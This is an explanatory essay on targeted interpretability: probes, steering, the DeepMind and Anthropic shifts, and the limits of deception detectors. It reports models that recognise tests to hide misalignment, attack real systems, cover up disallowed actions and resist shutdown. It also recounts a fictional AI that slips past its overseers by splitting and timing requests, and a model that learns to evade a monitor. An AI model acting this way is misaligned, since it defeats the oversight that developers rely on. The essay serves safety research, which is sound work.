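# Targeted Interpretability: Inspecting Only the Safety-Critical Parts of an AI Model

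## What it means to inspect only the dangerous parts of a model

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. The field exists because nobody writes the rules of a modern AI model by hand. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the outputs are good enough to use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

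Targeted interpretability examines only the computations that bear on severe harm, such as those involved in deception, planning and dangerous knowledge, and leaves the rest of the network unexplained. Whole-model understanding, also called ambitious interpretability or complete reverse engineering, instead aims to explain all of a network's computation. This broader aim set much of the field's agenda for years, but since late 2025 two prominent corporate teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have moved away from it.

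### What there is to inspect

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts with a list of numbers for each token, typically several thousand numbers long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. Then a bank of neurons processes each list. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires more or less strongly depending on the result. Both steps add their output to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

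An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. A text of 1,000 tokens produces 60,000 activations in a model with 60 layers.

Researchers can analyze these numbers by treating each activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line in that space along which some concept appears to vary. To measure how strongly the concept is present in an activation *h*, researchers compute its dot product with the direction *v*, written *h·v*, by multiplying each number in *h* by the matching number in *v* and adding up the products. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the work of the team he leads at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda describes one of the crudest ways to find a direction. Researchers record the activations while a model reads a prompt like "you're in a test", record them again for "you are talking to a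 real user", and subtract the second set from the first. This cancels most of what the two prompts have in common and leaves a direction pointing from "real use" towards "test", along with some residue from the particular wording.

Directions usually run across many neurons, which has made it hard to read a model neuron by neuron. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when the company's researchers began looking at single neurons in language models, they found a few with a clear meaning, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The researchers attributed this to superposition, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron ends up serving many concepts. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions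 at exact right angles but vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and concepts stored along those directions interfere with each other only a little as long as few are active at the same time.

Superposition has been the standard account for years, but Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the classic evidence for it was misread. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of that evidence. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron responses have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained, though these percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He thinks that what looks like an arbitrary mixture mostly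 grew from a sensible starting point. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, understanding a whole model will take much less work, although someone who knows the job of every neuron will still have to work out how the neurons combine.

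### The tools

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one for lying, a researcher collects texts in which the model lies and texts in which it tells the truth, records the activations at some layer, and fits weights that make the weighted sum of those activations high for the lies and low for the truthful texts. The simplest probe consists of a direction *w* and a cut-off *b*, and it flags a token when *w·h*, the weighted sum of the token's activations *h*, exceeds *b*. In the 2010s, researchers used probes to test whether a layer's activations held the grammatical category of a word or the length of a sentence. They often did, but Barez and colleagues, who recount this work in their survey, urge caution in interpreting such results because a probe can pick up information that the model itself never uses.

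Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. It is a second network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few features: *h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a direction in a large learned dictionary and nearly all of the amounts *a* are zero. It is trained to reproduce the original activation closely while using few features at once. People or another AI model then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the dictionary would cover at most about 3% of the model's concepts. The sum is also only approximate, so the features leave some of the model's computation unexplained.

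Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary sentences. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, a second copy turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards a close match between the original and reconstructed activations. This objective does not directly require the description to be true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

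These tools only let a researcher observe the model. Finding out whether a component matters requires interfering with it. In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with zero or an average value and runs the model again to see what changes. In steering, the researcher changes behaviour by adding a direction *v* to the activations *h*, or subtracting it, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration, amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

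A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. Amodei gives the example of a model naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for "Dallas" activates a feature for "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". When he wrote, researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

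### One question or all of them

Suppose a model keeps a company's accounts and reports that a payment went through when it did not. To check whether the model is lying, an auditor could use a probe, which requires a set of honest and dishonest answers, a direction at some layer that separates them, and a threshold. The probe gives each token a score. The auditor doesn't need to know how the model parsed the request, added up the figures or chose its verbs.

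Explaining what every part of a model does is a much larger task. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of an annual map of the field, defines reverse engineering as splitting a model into interacting components, formally describing what each computes, and validating their causal effects. A complete account of this kind would answer the question about the payment, along with questions nobody had thought to ask. A lie detector cannot answer those other questions. A low score is equally consistent with an honest mistake and with a kind of lie that the auditor's examples did not include.

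In targeted interpretability, a "part" of a model is a computation that researchers identify by what it does. Dangerous computation is not confined to a separate section of the model. A direction for lying, for example, may span thousands of neurons that also do harmless work, and the same neurons may carry a dozen other directions. Finding the boundary of such a computation is itself a research problem.

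Three targets come up often. One is strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about an outcome. It matters for catastrophe because it undermines the tests that would catch other dangers. A model that hides a harmful tendency from its testers can pass those tests and reach real users or a company's critical systems. Talking to the model does not solve this problem. Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them, since the answer may be informative but is not reliable.

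Planning matters because most disasters that depend on a model's own initiative, such as gathering money, access or power, take many steps, and each step can look harmless by itself. If people can see the computation that selects the later steps inside the network early on, they have a chance to intervene before the harm. But planning itself is not dangerous. Anthropic's researchers have seen a model plan a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, and a detector that fired on every case like that would be useless as an alarm. The detector needs to target planning towards something harmful, which is much harder to define.

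A model's dangerous knowledge can cause harm through a human user, even if the model has no aims of its own. A user with bad intentions might get more help with a biological or cyber weapon than the internet already offers. Developers train models to refuse, but there are many ways to trick a model into answering, and Amodei points out that developers discover these tricks only in practice. He hopes that looking inside a model would show which dangerous things it knows and allow developers to block the tricks systematically. Developers also have to look for knowledge in a different place than lying or planning, which happen in the activations of a particular conversation. Knowledge is stored in the weights and may leave no trace in any activation until someone asks the right question.

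### How the field moved

The ambition to explain everything in a model came from early successes. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues launched the "Circuits" programme on image models, which Barez and colleagues describe as treating networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. A year later Elhage and colleagues extended it to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, comparing the task to turning a complicated binary file back into readable source code. The LessWrong essay *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites this passage to explain that the original motive was safety, because people kept discovering capabilities in models years after training them and source code would let them find the bad ones in advance. By mid-2024 sparse autoencoders worked on models with billions of parameters,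 and the plan looked feasible to many people.

Amodei's essay appeared in April 2025, near the high point of this optimism. It set Anthropic the goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That goal is about detection, whereas the field's long effort to build something like an MRI, which the essay also describes, aims to understand the whole model. The "brain scan" Amodei hopes to run on new models would check for tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, and vulnerability to jailbreaks, as well as the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Much of this checkup is already targeted inspection. Amodei also worried about timing, because he bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable diagnostic within 5–10 years, but AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

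On 1 December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to reverse engineer models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, gives three reasons. Models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying directly, including hints of scheming and awareness of being tested. Ambitious interpretability work, by the team and by others, had made disappointing progress. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, in which large models take many actions over long stretches of written reasoning.

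The team also listed obstacles to a full account. Superposition occurs across layers as well as within them. A model's behaviour increasingly depends on long conversations and calls to outside tools, so an explanation of a single pass through the network covers less of it. When a researcher ablates one component, others may take over its function, an effect called self-repair, which makes the component look less important than it was. Sparse autoencoders also leave a significant approximation error, and Google DeepMind's researchers saw no sign of this error going away.

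Their verdict on sparse autoencoders is more credible because they had spent much of 2024 working on them. For the first half of that year, they tried to improve the trade-off between how accurately an autoencoder copies an activation and how few features it uses. The trade-off improved, but the team could not say how useful a lower error was. They learned more by testing the method on practical tasks. They had predicted that a probe built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Results on removing knowledge from models were similarly poor. Sparse autoencoders were, however, good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as internal signs of whether a model has facts about a person or a place. Nanda concludes that they work well when a researcher does not know what is going on and wants hypotheses, but do worse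 than simple probes and steering when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change.

That finding is partly encouraging for targeted interpretability, because a researcher who has named the target in advance can use the tools that take few resources. But finding a danger that nobody has named requires the discovery tools, which leave a large remainder unexplained.

The example that most impressed the DeepMind team came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, built from a single pair of contrasting prompts, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no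 better than the subtraction. The example supports the DeepMind team's case, but the team notes that it is hard to verify that the change in behaviour comes from suppressing the awareness rather than from a side effect of the subtraction.

Google DeepMind's researchers called the ambitious programme one bet among several and conceded that it might still work with time and investment. They did not ask others to stop, but argued that the next researcher to join the field would do more good on problems with measurable results. They also wanted work that produces results within about ten years, and most valued results within two to five, so a reader who is confident that powerful AI is decades away has less reason to follow them.

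Anthropic's team followed a year later. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term agenda of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The DeepMind team had dwelt on disappointment, whereas Lindsey begins with the need to explain why Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Explaining such behaviour often requires knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted. The team also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and use, especially because the reasoning that models write out is becoming a less reliable guide to what they compute. It hopes to anticipate how training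 will shape future models, and it still plans to do basic science on model cognition and generalisation.

Researchers at OpenAI still pursue the full aim, including Leo Gao, who has defended it publicly and works on weight-sparse models, networks with most of their connections removed so that the remaining ones are easier to follow. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Work on the full aim also continued elsewhere after DeepMind changed course. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30–60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability and, in its entry *Reverse engineering*, that 100–200 worked on that approach.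 These estimates are rough, and many researchers do some of both.

The DeepMind team's term "pragmatic" only partly overlaps with "targeted". Pragmatic work is chosen for its usefulness. A researcher picks a goal that matters for safety, finds a task on today's models that tracks progress towards it, and tries the simplest methods first. Those methods include rewriting the prompt and reading what the model has written, which don't involve looking inside the model. When the team studied why models resist being shut down, for instance, it looked for small changes to the prompt that would stop the behaviour. Targeted work is defined by which of a model's internal computations it examines. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 counts as both. A five-year project to trace every component involved in deception in one small model would be targeted, but it would be pragmatic only if it were chosen to help with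 a specific task.

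## The argument for inspecting only part of a model, and the objections to it

The case for targeted interpretability rests on five premises:

1. A catastrophe that a model causes requires one of a few capacities, such as deception, long-range planning or dangerous knowledge.
2. Each of these capacities leaves a recognisable trace inside the model.
3. Researchers can find the trace without understanding the rest of the model.
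4. They can check that they have found what they think they have found.
5. Finding it helps in time to prevent harm.

Doubts about the premises add up. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, all five would hold with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. But some uses need weaker premises than others. Showing that a model lied on one occasion requires the premises to hold only for that occasion, whereas declaring the model safe requires them to hold for every route to catastrophe, including routes nobody has thought of.

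### Harm without deceit

Deception seems central because it undermines the tests that would catch other dangers. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a misaligned system that deceives its evaluators and, once deployed, poisons the training data of future models. A reliable lie detector would stop this during evaluation. Developers could then find a failure, change the training and test again, instead of having only one chance to get the training right.

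Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give a reason to single out strategic deception from other ways of misleading people. Chatbots that flatter their users may feed delusions in vulnerable people, which is harmful, but developers can see flattery in a model's behaviour, measure it and train it away. A model that recognises tests and deliberately misleads its testers could prevent them from doing the same for deception.

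FAR.AI's argument depends on the evaluations being otherwise comprehensive. If no test covers the dangerous situation, a model can pass every test honestly and still cause a disaster. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the example of a model that introduces a security hole into critical monitoring code. The model could do this because it is scheming or merely because it is confused. A reckless model might even admit the risk if asked, but go ahead because nobody asked. Models have already attacked real computer systems, and a lie detector would not flag an attack that involved no lie.

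People can also be deceived when no part of a system has lied. Cicero, an AI that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, made promises to other players and then broke them, and commentators have disagreed about how to describe this. On one reading, its messages accurately reported its plan at the time, but a separate planning component later found a better move, so the other players were still misled.

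A narrower version of the premise holds. If a test would normally reveal a dangerous tendency, a model with that tendency can pass only by behaving differently during the test. To do that reliably, it usually has to recognize the test and conceal the tendency, at least to some extent. Researchers need other targets for dangers that the tests don't cover. Dangerous knowledge is already one such target, and recklessness would be another. Each target they add also adds work and brings the strategy closer to the whole-model understanding it was supposed to replace.

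### Harmless steps that combine into deception

Nate Soares's essay *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) is a well-known challenge to the idea that deception leaves a recognisable trace. In its fictional scenario, an AI is designing something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends batches of experiments to a human-run biology lab. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it has acquired internal mechanisms that detect the start of a deceptive thought and shut it down.

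One batch of instructions grows unusually long. A process inside the AI checks it for problems by reducing the plan to an outline and criticising the outline, a method that has worked well recently. The process finds that longer messages have led to disproportionately longer delays at the lab. Extrapolating from this pattern, the AI estimates a more than 1% chance that this message will lock up the lab for 200 years. The delays actually occur because people read long messages before acting on them and often discard them. The AI has no memory of the discarded messages because its developers kept such interruptions out of its training, so its only evidence is the unexplained delays.

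The AI's inhibitions would block the thought "can I change these instructions so that nobody reviews them?" but not a search for patterns in the delays. The AI finds that novelty matters as well as length, and that the delays correlate with the style of the operators' questions that day. The search then stalls because its next steps would concern the operators' reviews. A monitoring process detects the stall but not its cause, and tries another general method. It translates the problem into an abstract graph of nodes and weighted links, a format the AI also uses for strategy games and network routing, and searches for a solution there.

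In the graph, each operator is a node, and their tendency to check outputs carefully is a weight on a link. The search finds that the AI can get past its overseers by waiting for a particular weekday and sending about a dozen much smaller requests first. The AI's inhibitions never fired, because they had never needed to work on graphs. Making them fire there might damage its ability to play games or route data.

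Soares concludes that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. In his story, misleading the operators would in fact serve the AI's immediate goals, and a general problem-solver gets better at exploiting facts of every kind as it learns to combine its methods. Training can remove crude forms of deception without much harm to the AI's abilities, but removing its habit of looking at a problem from another angle would cripple it. Soares expects interpretability tools to face the same problem, because some combinations of methods will be so abstract that a detector couldn't catch them without also flagging ordinary reasoning. It also follows that honesty in an early system is weak evidence that a more capable one will be honest.

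The story shows only that this could happen. Soares calls it unlikely and too specific, though he argues that any real set of problem-solving methods would have some other gap. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, asked why the nearest route around the inhibitions would be a translation into graphs rather than something far more mundane. Soares agreed that the question was fair.

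The AI also turns to the graph only because something blocked the direct thought. If researchers had only read its activations, without training it to avoid certain thoughts, it would presumably have had the direct thought, and a detector could have caught it. The story is therefore stronger evidence against using a detector as a training signal than against using one only to observe, although a capable model might come up with an abstract route even without that training.

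Soares sees two ways to prevent deception. Developers could build an AI with goals that deception really would not serve, so that it could consider the question freely and conclude that it should not deceive. Or they could ensure that an AI's methods never combine in deceptive ways, which he thinks would take much more mastery of the AI's workings than people expect. This would probably involve approving the domains in which the AI may reason and having people review any clever new combination of methods that sharply raises its predicted chance of success.

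### What a deceiver has to keep track of

A natural reply to Soares is that any method of reliably causing a false belief requires some representation of what is true, what the other party believes and how they will react. Even in the graph, the operators' vigilance appears as a set of weights. If such information must be somewhere in the network, a good enough tool should be able to find it.

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) gives reasons to doubt the last step. Calling a system deceptive describes it in terms of beliefs and desires, which Angelou and Smith call the intentional level. Interpretability mostly describes how a network computes, which is the algorithmic level. In the most convenient case, one variable in the network corresponds to one intentional state. For example, some models have a direction that reliably triggers a refusal,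 so a researcher can tell whether the model "has decided to refuse" by measuring along that direction. Angelou and Smith think that many plans for deception detectors rest on the unstated assumption that deception will work the same way.

An intentional state could consist of several simpler states, each with its own mechanism. A network might also represent the same fact in three slightly different ways and use one or another depending on how someone phrases the question. A probe fitted to one could miss the others.

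The hardest possibility is that no part of the network corresponds to the state. A chess program that searches through possible continuations "knows" that one move is better than another, but that knowledge lies in the whole search process, and an observer could not read it from any single fact about the algorithm. Angelou and Smith borrow an illustration from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined a visitor to Oxford seeing the colleges, libraries and offices and then asking where the university is. Searching a network for the component responsible for deception could be the same kind of mistake.

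Smith and colleagues later argued that a detector can work on cases unlike its training examples only if the cases share some consistent mechanism inside the model. Interrogating people, for example, works to the extent that it does because lying tends to be stressful. When they wrote, in late 2025, language models did have a shared mechanism, but it was in the text. Models had difficulty carrying out complicated deception without writing out their intentions, so anyone who read the chain of thought could catch them. Anthropic's interpretability team now considers written reasoning an increasingly unreliable guide, which makes this less reassuring.

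Deception would be easiest to detect inside the network if some feature had to activate whenever the model deceives. A feature that tracks whether statements are true, regardless of who makes them, would also help. At the other extreme, Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just a giant table of stored answers. An outside observer would count some of the answers as lies, but nothing inside the table would distinguish them from the rest. No real model could work entirely like this, because storing every answer GPT-3 could give to every input would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Smith and colleagues consider something like the chess search more realistic, and suggest that models which reason in activations instead of words might somewhat resemble it.

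They also expect simpler kinds of deception to run on separate, specialised mechanisms. In one experiment they discuss, a model learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. It may have been planning to fool the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit of describing some applicants more harshly. If it was only a habit, a detector looking for thoughts about the monitor would find none.

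So the argument about what a deceiver must track applies much better to planned deception than to trained habits. It also applies less well to bullshit, in which a speaker says whatever will please the listener without caring whether it is true. A model that does this must represent its listener well, but it need not represent any truth it contradicts.

Angelou and Smith propose breaking strategic deception into the abilities it requires. A model has to represent the world, itself and its users, and pursue a goal over a long period. If someone is reading its reasoning, it also has to hide part of that reasoning. Most of these abilities occur all the time in ordinary use, so researchers can collect plenty of examples before any model schemes. But a good tutor also models what its student believes, so a detector would have to recognise the harmful combination of abilities, which is again the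 difficulty Soares described.

A reader of their essay objected that they were asking for too much, since even narrowing a state down to half of the network would be progress. The authors largely agreed. Their claim was that plans should not depend on finding a convenient correspondence for every important state, not that no such correspondences exist. One of them also accepted that a probe trained on labelled examples might work without any theory of how the two levels relate, although someone would still have to decide which examples are deceptive. Refusal has a trace that is easy to read, but finding out whether strategic deception has one too will take experiments rather than reasoning about what deception must involve.

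### Answers that depend on the rest of the model

The hope of finding the trace separately, if it exists, predates the recent change of direction at the big laboratories. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from 2023, one participant argued that an explanation could be useful if it covered an important part of what a model does, or just the gist. The participant was hopeful because they thought models, though very messy, contain real structure that people can understand. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a similar approach.

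A commenter on Leo Gao's essay defending whole-model understanding explained why answers about one part of a model are hard to establish. The commenter argued that nobody could hold everything about an AI in their head, since it has absorbed too much detail about the world. A more modest goal would be to answer any specific question, given plenty of time. But a perfect answer to even one question requires an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it, which takes knowledge of the whole model.

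Some arithmetic makes this concrete. The components of a language model add their outputs to a shared list of numbers, so, leaving aside a final rescaling, the model's preference for an honest answer over a dishonest one is a sum:

*D* = *D*(studied) + *D*(rest)

Suppose the studied components favour the honest answer by 3 points. The model as a whole then favours the honest answer unless the remaining components favour the dishonest one by 3 points or more. If researchers have run a prompt, they know the total and can subtract to find how much the remaining components contributed. For a prompt that nobody has run, they need a limit on how large that contribution could be, and they can't get one without analysing the remaining components.

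Researchers have found "negative heads", attention components that push against the answer other components support. Negative heads and self-repair make it hard in practice to be confident about any part of a model studied in isolation.

Barez and colleagues warn about a similar mistake in safety reports. They imagine a team that reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computation, when the circuit is in the other 70%. Another team inspects the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds nothing and calls the model safer, but a feature with a harmless-sounding description could still contribute to deception. Barez and colleagues recommend that teams report what they covered, for instance that they found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores. These scores measure how much each connection matters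 to an output.

Even a high coverage figure can reassure people too much. Researchers often measure how much of a model they have explained by how well the explained part predicts text. A component that improves the model's prediction by 5 bits on one token in a million improves the average by only 0.000005 bits per token, so leaving it out of the explanation would barely change the coverage figure. Rare, dangerous behaviour could depend on a component like that.

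The same objection applies to claims of full understanding. In a discussion of interpretability's limits, one participant suggested that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the suspicious remainder. Another replied that what counts as understanding today can rely on a lot of unexplained information in the exact values of the features, and that many pieces that make sense individually may combine into something unexpected. Interpretability is also far from explaining 99.9% of a model. One participant estimated that existing explanations accounted for roughly 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they tried to explain.

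A series of papers on very small networks shows that even a thorough explanation can turn out to be incomplete. The networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the different ways of rearranging a few objects. According to Barez and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks in 2023 using representation theory. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another based on cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and proposed a framework that covered the two. Each explanation looked sound when it appeared, and these networks are tiny compared with a commercial language model. A fuller explanation leaves less room for hidden structure, but no one has yet shown how to rule out such structure.

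### Gao's case for understanding everything

Gao argues that full understanding is worth pursuing partly because it can distinguish between hypotheses that fit the same behaviour. For example, a scheming model and a well-meaning one may give the same answers. Gao compares studying a model from outside to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a little information and the overall picture can be confusing or wrong. A programmer with a proper debugger may suddenly notice many mistaken assumptions, including some they didn't know they were making.

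Gao also expects future AI to look very different from today's models. If nobody knows why a safety method works, it could stop working at any time. A researcher who does know can better judge whether it will work on a new system, and may get some warning before it fails.

The debugging argument also partly supports targeted work. To learn whether a model schemed on one occasion, researchers need to understand what drove its behaviour then, and can ignore unrelated abilities such as conjugating French verbs. But much of a debugger's value comes from exposing assumptions that nobody thought to question, and searching for a fixed list of dangers is badly suited to that.

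The argument about future systems is a bigger problem for the targeted strategy. When researchers find a direction by subtracting activations, they don't learn why it exists or whether the next model will have it. They have to search again in every new model, which takes little effort but may fail. The commenter who raised the problem of hidden structure agreed that many of the ambitious projects are more likely to remain useful for very different AI systems.

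Gao argues that the ambitious programme does have a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace a feature's real activations with ones predicted from its written explanation and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao and others have come up with, so the field uses looser tests and plans to tighten them. The strictest tests give researchers a goal, but the zero scores show how far the field is from full understanding, which Gao concedes might be impossible. Gao also suggests that the methods might explain a small part of an existing model, in which case ambitious research would supply tools for targeted inspection.

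### Catching one act and clearing a whole model

Google DeepMind's team responds to the problem of hidden structure by choosing questions that depend on it less. In its example of a security hole in monitoring code, researchers would investigate whether the model was scheming or confused. The developer should raise the alarm and look for a comprehensive fix if the model was scheming, but if it was confused, the developer should still take precautions and need not treat the security hole as an attack. Researchers can compare the two explanations by changing the circumstances, examining the model's reasoning and looking at its activations.

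The team describes its aim as narrow incrimination, as opposed to universal exoneration. Researchers can incriminate a model with good evidence about one act, but to exonerate it they would have to show that it never schemes under any circumstances. The team considers interpretability good at producing unexpected insights but weak at being complete or precise, so it looks for uses that don't require completeness.

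Hidden structure can still mislead an investigation of a single action by the model. For example, a direction that seems to indicate deceit might instead track fiction. But the investigators have the prompt and can run the entire model on it repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. Someone trying to show that the model is safe, by contrast, has to make claims about prompts that nobody has written yet.

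Under this approach, an investigation can't start until someone notices a suspicious act, and they may never notice one if the model schemes successfully. A commenter who works on AI control, which aims to design safeguards that hold even against a hostile model, doubted that evidence from inside a model would persuade other people that it was deceptive. The commenter added that interpretability doesn't obviously help anyone use a model safely once they know it is scheming. Smith and colleagues also expect developers to want proof that a detector works before taking a costly step such as pausing a deployment. They thought the field lacked the examples of real strategic deception needed for that proof.

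The value of a clean result depends on how many real cases the detector would catch. Let *p* be the probability that a model is deceptive before the test, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. If the detector finds nothing, the probability becomes:

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose *p* is 10% and *f* is 1%. With a recall of 90%, a clean result lowers the probability of deception from 10% to about 1.1%. If the detector performs well on practice examples but catches only 20% of real deception by a capable model, the probability falls only to about 8%, and developers who see only the practice score would be far too confident.

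In May 2025, Neel Nanda responded to the hope, expressed in Amodei's essay the month before, that interpretability could become a highly reliable safeguard. Nanda had once shared this hope, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its own thoughts. He now thought the comparison unfair, because it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. He asked whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule out a deception circuit. He guessed that important abilities, including deception, belong to the cleaner part of a model's structure and not to its long tail of odd special cases, but said he couldn't be sure.

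He suggested that high reliability might mean about a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he didn't expect any current line of research to achieve that for superintelligence. His main reservation was that large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs he couldn't predict. In the meantime, he recommended layering several imperfect defences. Probes use little enough compute to run all the time, and when one fires, it can trigger a check that uses more, such as having another model read the chain of thought. Interpretability can also improve behavioural tests, as the steering of Sonnet 4.5 later showed.

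Combining safety checks helps only if they miss different cases. Suppose that reading the chain of thought misses 20% of dangerous cases and a probe misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of cases get past both. If the probe misses every case that the chain-of-thought check misses, 20% still get through, the same as without the probe. The two checks may miss different cases, because companies put much more effort into shaping what models say than into shaping their activations. Training a model against a probe would weaken that advantage by rewarding thoughts that the probe doesn't detect.

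Rob Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview with Nanda gives a rough idea of what might be good enough. Picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" if they use other techniques to fill the gaps. This is plausible if the gaps are scattered at random, but if they always cover the same kind of scheming, the detector will consistently miss it.

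The original argument is therefore stronger for some uses than for others. To explain one suspicious act, researchers need a trace of what caused it and a sound way to check that trace, for which formal tests exist. They don't need to assume that every catastrophe involves deception, planning or dangerous knowledge. A monitor that serves as one layer of defence needs to find traces in many cases, including some that the other layers miss, and this seems more achievable for planned deception than for trained habits. Certifying a model as safe would require a complete list of dangerous capacities, a trace in every case and a search that missed nothing, and nobody has established any of the three.

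## How one could know that the relevant part was found

Suppose researchers report that they have found the part of a model that produces its lies. They could mean that this part contains information about lying, that the model uses the information, that the part can produce the lies without the rest of the network, or that no other part can produce them. Each claim needs a different test, and people often cite evidence for a weak claim as if it supported a stronger one.

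| Claim | Test | What can still be wrong after a good result |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Probe | The model may never use it |
| The model uses it | Intervention, such as ablation | The intervention may have broken something more general |
| This part suffices for the behaviour | Faithfulness | Another part may be able to take over |
| No other part does the same job | Completeness | Nobody can try every combination of parts on every prompt |

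### Information that is present and information that is used

A small network might receive a person's name and age and have to output whether the person is an adult. If its first layer copies both inputs, a probe on that layer will recover the name perfectly, but changing the name will never change the output. Similarly, a probe for deception could succeed because a model continuing a novel about a swindler has to keep track of the swindler's lies, whether or not the model is lying to anyone itself.

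*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the field's unsolved problems, because probes detect correlations in activations, and what they find may not cause the model's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from philosophy under which a component represents something only if its function is to carry that information and so to drive appropriate behaviour. By that definition, the first layer of the small network carries the name but does not represent it.

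To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to interfere with its computation. Besides ablation and steering, they can use patching, in which they run the model on one prompt and copy in a component's activation from a different prompt. Patching is a more specific test than ablation because the replacement is an activation the component does produce on another prompt.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows why the choice of test matters. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons with large effects on the answer. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to reworded questions and to ten new ones. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons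 the values they had taken on other capital questions, the preference barely moved. Their values were nearly the same every time, typically about 2.5 with a deviation of about 0.12. The model needed this constant signal, but Yavuz found no sign that it carried information about particular capitals.

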